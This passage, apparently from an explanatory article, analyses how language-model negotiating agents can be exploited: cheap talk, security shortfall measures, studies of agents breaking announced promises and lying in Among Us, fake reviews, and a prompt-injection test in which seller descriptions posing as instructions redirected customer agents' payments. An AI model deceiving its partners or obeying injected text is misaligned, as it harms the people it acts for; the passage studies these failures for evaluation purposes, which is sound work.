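$A^i_t$ measures how much better the agent did from round $t$ on than in comparable games, and $A^j_t$ measures the same for its partner. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term, and $\gamma$ gives recent rounds more weight. The sum is positive if the agent has recently done well and negative if it has done badly. The agent learns to help its partner in the first case and hurt it in the second, so the resulting policy resembles tit-for-tat.

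When Piche and colleagues trained new partners against frozen copies of these agents, the partners learned to cooperate. The finding comes from eight training runs, and two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents had become greedy, so the average includes agents that offered little to exploit. The agents were also not perfectly safe, since they averaged 26.2 against separately trained greedy agents, which averaged 30. Mutual greed gives each side 27.5.

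The learned partners were probably not exact best responses either. As with tit-for-tat, a best response takes what it can in the last round, but in Trust-and-Split the gain is small. If a partner with the losing hand asks for all ten coins instead of none, it gets five coins, worth 5 to it, while the agent's payoff drops from 100 to 50. A learner trained only on its own reward could easily miss such a small gain.

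The same imbalance appears in full games. Agents trained to maximise the two players' total reward averaged 49.9 with copies of themselves. Against greedy agents, they averaged 17.5, while the greedy agents averaged 50.6. Compared with mutual cooperation, the greedy agents gained 0.7 per round and their partners lost 32.4.

### Why a profit-seeking exploiter does not measure security shortfall

An exploiter trained to maximize its own payoff isn't trained to minimize the agent's, so its results may not reveal any of the agent's security shortfall. For example, if the agent always plays B in Bach or Stravinsky, the exploiter would also play B and miss the shortfall of 4/3.

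In the auction, a profit-seeking exploiter would try to persuade the agent to bid close to nothing, while a partner that wanted to hurt the agent would try to persuade it to bid 100 for an item worth 30, so that it won the auction but lost 70. The prompt search would discard the second kind of message because the partner would lose the auction and earn nothing.

An evaluator can measure the shortfall by running the same search but rewarding the partner for lowering the agent's payoff. The evaluator also needs the agent's security value, which is zero if the agent can leave with a payoff of zero and no policy guarantees more. In a complicated task without such an option, calculating the security value may be as hard as testing the agent.

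### What each definition requires

The table compares the definitions for a language-model agent that exchanges free text. "Lower bound" assumes the evaluator retests the exploiter on new games. "Comparison" means the score can help compare agents tested the same way, but may be above or below the true value.

| Definition | Agent's payoffs | Partner's payoffs | Equilibrium | Partner set | Search | Result |
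|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NashConv | Yes | Yes | No | No | Profit-seeking, for each side | Lower bound for one pair of policies |
| Security shortfall | Yes | No | No | No | Minimising | Lower bound if the security value is known |
| Largest loss to any partner | Yes | No | If used as the baseline | No | Minimising | Lower bound |
| Partner gain | No | Yes | If used as the baseline | No | Profit-seeking | Lower bound |
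| Own loss | Yes | Yes | If used as the baseline | No | Profit-seeking | Comparison |
| Equilibrium-relative loss | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Profit-seeking | Comparison |
| Partner's largest lead | Yes | Yes, in the same unit | No | No | For the largest lead | Lower bound |
| Mean payoff over a population | Yes | No | No | Yes | None | Exact, apart from sampling error |
| Largest loss to exploiters in a population | Yes | Yes | If used as the baseline | Yes | None | Exact for that population, apart from sampling error |
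| External regret | Yes | No | No | One partner | None | Exact for the recorded moves |
| Policy regret | Yes | No | No | Yes | For the best policy against each partner | Lower bound |
| Manipulability of a learning rule | Yes | Yes | Stackelberg value | No | Profit-seeking, over the whole learning period | Lower bound if the Stackelberg value is known |

The agent's own loss gives only a comparison, because a better exploiter may increase or decrease that loss. The population scores require no search for an exploiter because they include only the partners on a list.

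The evaluator can get more precise results when the partner cannot send messages and the agent chooses from a few moves. The evaluator can then sample the agent's choices and bound the best response's gain from above and below, as *Do Language Models Mix?* does for matching pennies. For Gemma 4 31B with a randomiser, an opponent that knew the model's exact probabilities would gain between 6.3% and 16.3% of its equilibrium payoff.

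## Exploitation through messages and through moves

In a negotiation, an agent's partner can do better either by making different offers or by saying different things about the same offers. A developer who wants to fix the agent needs to know which of the two harmed it.

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that have no direct effect on payoffs, bind nobody and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that such messages can still affect payoffs indirectly, because people respond to them. In the negotiation over 100 units, "my cost is 45" is cheap talk. The partner's demand for 70 is a move if the rules make it binding, even though it is made in words. Signing a contract is also a move.

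Some test environments record agents' messages separately from their moves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market that Microsoft built to study agents buying and selling for people. A business's agent can send a text message or an order proposal with items and prices, and a customer's agent accepts a proposal by sending a payment that names it.

### When talk can carry information

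There is always an equilibrium, called a babbling equilibrium, in which messages mean nothing. If the listener ignores the messages, the speaker has no reason to choose them carefully, and if the speaker chooses them at random, the listener is right to ignore them.

Whether the players can do better depends on how far their interests overlap. Farrell and Rabin imagine a job applicant who knows her own ability. If able people enjoy the demanding job and others would find it too stressful, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if everyone wants the demanding job because it pays more, the employer learns nothing from her claim. An agent in a general-sum game can therefore lower its payoff by ignoring its opponent's messages. In a zero-sum game it loses nothing by ignoring them because, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium is uninformative.

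Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model covers the cases in between. The speaker knows a number $t$, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The listener wants to guess $t$, but the speaker wants the guess to be $t+b$, and each wants the squared distance from its own target to be small. In equilibrium, the speaker can reveal only which of several intervals contains $t$. At the boundary between two intervals, the speaker must be indifferent between the two resulting guesses, which makes each interval $4b$ longer than the one below it. $N$ intervals therefore fit only if

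$$2bN(N-1)<1.$$

If $b$ is 0.05, an equilibrium can have up to three intervals, and with three the boundaries are at about 0.13 and 0.47. If $b$ is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium.

The model also shows why gullibility is not always a design flaw. When $b$ is 0.05, a listener that ignores all messages has an average squared error of 0.083, and the most informative equilibrium reduces this to 0.016. A listener that takes every claim literally hears $t+0.05$ and has an error of at most 0.0025. The speaker gets nearly everything it wants from this listener, yet the listener does better than in any equilibrium. The arrangement is unstable because the listener could subtract 0.05 from each claim, and the speaker would then exaggerate more.

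Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for messages about what the speaker will do. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if being believed gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. "I will cooperate" fails both tests in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In one version of the stag hunt, two stag hunters get 9 each, while a hunter who goes after rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise. "I will hunt stag" is self-committing in this game but not self-signalling, because a rabbit hunter would also like the other to believe it. Robert Aumann argued that talk is useless here, though Farrell and Rabin suspect it would help.

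Language models can make such judgements when prompted. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models* (2023), a model that first considered whether the other player was telling the truth about its next move found the best response in all 50 test games. Without that step, it found the best response in 33.

### Comparing an open channel with a closed one

To measure what messages add, an evaluator can test the same agent with the channel open and with it closed. If $\Sigma$ contains all partner policies and $\Sigma_0$ only those that send no messages, the difference is

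$$\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma}u_j(\pi,\sigma)-\max_{\sigma\in\Sigma_0}u_j(\pi,\sigma).$$

The difference cannot be negative, because a partner with an open channel can stay silent. But when the evaluator has to search for both partners, each term is only a lower bound, so the estimated difference may be too high or too low.

Messages usually work by changing what later moves achieve, so this difference does not generally isolate the part of the partner's gain that is due to messages. Suppose that in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates if its partner has promised to cooperate and defects otherwise. The table gives the partner's payoff.

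| Partner's message | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Promises to cooperate | 3 | 5 |

The partner can get at most 5 with the channel open and 1 with it closed, a difference of 4. But the partner gains 4 from the promise if it defects and only 3 if it cooperates. It gains 2 from defecting after a promise and only 1 without one, so there is no unique way to divide the total between the message and the move.

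Closing the channel can also change the baseline. Two agents of this kind get 3 each when they can talk, because they promise to cooperate, and 1 each when they can't. Relative to these baselines, the partner gains 2 with the channel open and nothing with it closed, so the channel adds 2 instead of 4. The evaluator should report the payoffs in all four cases along with any difference.

Closing the channel completely also stops the agent from asking questions or suggesting a compromise. Blocking only the partner's messages avoids this. Some agents may behave oddly when they expect text and receive none, so replacing the partner's messages with a fixed, neutral one is a useful second control.

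In Bach or Stravinsky, one agent goes to whichever concert its partner announces, and to Bach (B) if it hears nothing. Another agent ignores messages and always plays B. The table gives the payoffs when each agent plays with two different partners, listing the agent's payoff first. One partner best-responds to the agent, and the other always plays Stravinsky (S) and announces it when it can.

| Agent | Channel | Best-responding partner | Partner that always plays S |
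|---|---|---|---|
| Believes announcements | Open | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Believes announcements | Closed | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ignores announcements | Open or closed | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

By saying "I will play S", the best-responding partner gains 1 and makes the believing agent lose 2. The statement is true and passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, so a search for lies would miss it.

The agent that ignores messages can't be steered this way, but it also can't coordinate with a partner that always plays S. If a share $s$ of partners always play S and the rest best-respond, the agent that ignores messages averages $4(1-s)$, while the believing agent always gets 2. Ignoring messages is therefore better only if fewer than half the partners always play S.

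An agent could instead announce B itself and ignore the reply. If both players announce their own favourites this way, the announcements cancel out. Farrell and Rabin cite experiments on a similar game in which one-way communication coordinated people much better than two-way communication. They also cite a result by Rabin that after enough rounds of talk, each player can expect at least what it would get at the other's favourite equilibrium, because it can always agree to that equilibrium. Here that minimum is 2 for the agent, the same as the believing agent gets.

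### What a message can change

Messages can exploit an agent in several ways, which call for different checks.

| What the message changes | Example in the negotiation | How an evaluator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about private facts | The partner overstates its cost | Compare the claim with the true cost |
| Beliefs about future moves | The partner promises better terms next time and doesn't offer them | Compare the promise with the later offer |
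| The sense of a fair price | The partner mentions a very low share early on, or invents a spending limit | Change the number and see whether the agent accepts a different share |
| The agent's instructions | The partner's text poses as an order from the agent's developer | See whether it still works when clearly labelled as the partner's |

The categories overlap. An invented spending limit is a false claim about a private fact, but it can also work as an anchor, a number that pulls the agent's idea of a reasonable price towards it. The agent may concede even if it doubts that the limit is real.

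A partner can mislead by making false claims about private facts, such as the misstated hands in Trust-and-Split, or by leaving things out. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) studied trading agents that wrote private notes to themselves and public comments to the other traders. The notes averaged 83.5 words and the comments 40, a gap the paper uses as a measure of hoarded information. The gap alone is weak evidence, since the agents may simply have left their working out of the public comments. Prompting the agents to be strategic had no robust effect on how they communicated.

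Magentic Marketplace tested false claims more directly by varying a business's description between runs. The description contained honest text, fake credentials, invented reviews or alarming claims about competitors. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted the manipulative versions, which had almost no effect on Sonnet 4.5. Fake credentials and invented reviews increased payments from two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

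The control was an honest description, so the experiment measures the effect of deception compared with ordinary advertising rather than with silence. The results are reported as payments to the manipulative business, which indicate partner gain. Customers lose only if another business would have served them better or more cheaply. Bansal and colleagues used a measure that could show this loss, the value of a suitable order minus the price paid, but in other experiments.

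### Broken promises in repeated games

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often language models break their word and who benefits. Five agents play the same game for ten rounds. In each round, every agent writes a private plan, the agents announce their intended actions in turn, and each chooses privately after seeing all the announcements. They then see what everyone did and rate each other's trustworthiness. The study used GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6 in six games, with 20 runs of each of 126 combinations of game and group.

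Separating the stages shows whether an agent had already planned to break its word. An earlier companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), assigned the announcements, so every model had the same opportunities to break a promise. This makes models easier to compare, but it cannot show whether they would have made the promises on their own.

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. When playing with copies of itself, Claude broke none of its announcements in a game where the player who makes the least effort determines everyone's reward, but broke 61.9% in one where somebody has to volunteer for the group. Llama broke between 10.2% and 98.6% of its announcements, depending on the game, and GPT-5.2 broke between 15.3% and 96.7%.

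In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the agent's private plan. Shi and colleagues warn that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the model's choice. Their prompt also had the agent state separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

The Diner's Dilemma shows why the number of broken promises is a poor measure of exploitation. Five diners split a bill equally. An expensive dish is worth 10 to the person who orders it and costs 8, while a cheap one is worth 5 and costs 2. A diner always gains 3.80 by ordering the expensive dish instead of the cheap one, but each diner gets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one.

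In groups of their own copies, GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both ordered something other than what they had announced more than 96% of the time. The GPT agents ordered the expensive dish and got 2.00 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one and averaged 2.99, so misleading one another left them all better off.

Mixed groups produced exploitation. When a single Llama agent announced first among four GPT agents, its payoff averaged 0.82 and theirs averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents averaged 2.62. These payoffs are what we would expect if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one about 31% of the time with GPT and 52% with Claude. Compared with everyone ordering the expensive dish, each GPT agent gained 0.37 and Llama lost 1.18.

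Shi and colleagues explain this by saying that Llama treats announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treat them as cheap talk. But all their experiments included announcements, so they have no results without messages for comparison. When Llama played with copies of itself, it ordered the cheap dish even though the others had announced the expensive one, which counts against the explanation. In the two mixed groups, its choices matched the majority's announcements only 52% and 55% of the time, close to chance with two options. The results show that Llama was exploited in these groups, but not that messages were the cause.

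Which model exploited the other also depended on the mix of models in the group. When two Llama agents joined three GPT agents, the Llama agents averaged 4.38, which was 2.85 more than the GPT agents. The averages imply that GPT-5.2 now ordered the cheap dish about 90% of the time. In groups of Claude and GPT, neither model exploited the other. Both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round they announced the expensive dish truthfully, but their payoffs stayed at about 2.00 throughout.

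Lies can also fail to help the liar. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid detection by the rest of the crew. The agents were evasive more often than they lied outright, and deception rarely improved their chances of winning.

### Tone, prices and the first offer

The largest of these negotiation studies varied the agents' prompts. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, invited 253 people to write instructions for a negotiating agent and ran about 120,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, and they negotiated a lease, a job offer and the price of a chair.

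Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often, but claimed less when they did. Agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. This doesn't necessarily mean warmth makes an agent easier to exploit, because warm agents may close difficult deals that colder ones would lose, and those deals may have less value to claim.

The competition also can't separate the effects of words from those of moves, because a prompt that makes an agent friendlier may also change its offers and its willingness to walk away. The profit-seeking search in the previous section has the same limitation. To isolate the effect of wording, an evaluator could fix the sequence of offers and change only the text around them.

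Some weaknesses can be exploited without persuasion. In Magentic Marketplace, customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the least biased in one of the two markets, but it still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A business could profit from this by answering faster than its competitors. Blocking text messages would not protect the customer, because a proposal is a move. If the proposals are equally good, the customer loses nothing by taking the first, so an evaluator should also test cases where a better one arrives later.

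### Messages that pose as instructions

Language models receive their developer's instructions and their partner's messages as text, and may mistake one for the other. The marketplace experiment tested a tactic that exploits this, known as prompt injection, by including business descriptions that posed as instructions to the customer's agent. These descriptions often redirected all payments to the manipulative business when the customer's agent was GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B or Qwen3-4B. Models that resisted fake reviews generally resisted prompt injection too, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was somewhat vulnerable to the stronger version. Vaccaro and colleagues also note that established negotiation theory does not explain this tactic.

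Such an attack arguably counts as ordinary exploitation. The partner's text is part of the policy's input, so an agent that obeys it has a policy a partner can profit from. The agent's owner loses the same amount whether the agent believed a lie or followed a false order, and a partner that cares only about profit will use whichever works.

The argument for calling a false order a security failure is that the partner has taken over the agent's decision instead of influencing it. The order works by hiding who wrote it. A false claim about costs, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to accept a worse price, and the agent can weigh that reason against its own interests.

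The remedies also differ. An agent can refuse to treat its partner's text as instructions and lose very little, because it can still use the information in the text. Developers can therefore aim to block false orders completely. But an agent that stops believing anything its partner says loses the benefits of honest talk, as in Bach or Stravinsky, so how much it should trust a partner's claims depends on the partners it is likely to meet.

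Reporting the two kinds of result separately keeps one from hiding the other. An evaluator could report the partner's gain twice, first with messages that pose as instructions banned and then with them allowed. Evaluators also need to state a convention for classifying borderline messages, such as an invented marketplace rule that requires the agent to accept. One option is to tell the agent clearly that the text comes from its partner. If the message still works, the evaluator can count it as a false claim. If it no longer works, the evaluator can count it as a security failure.
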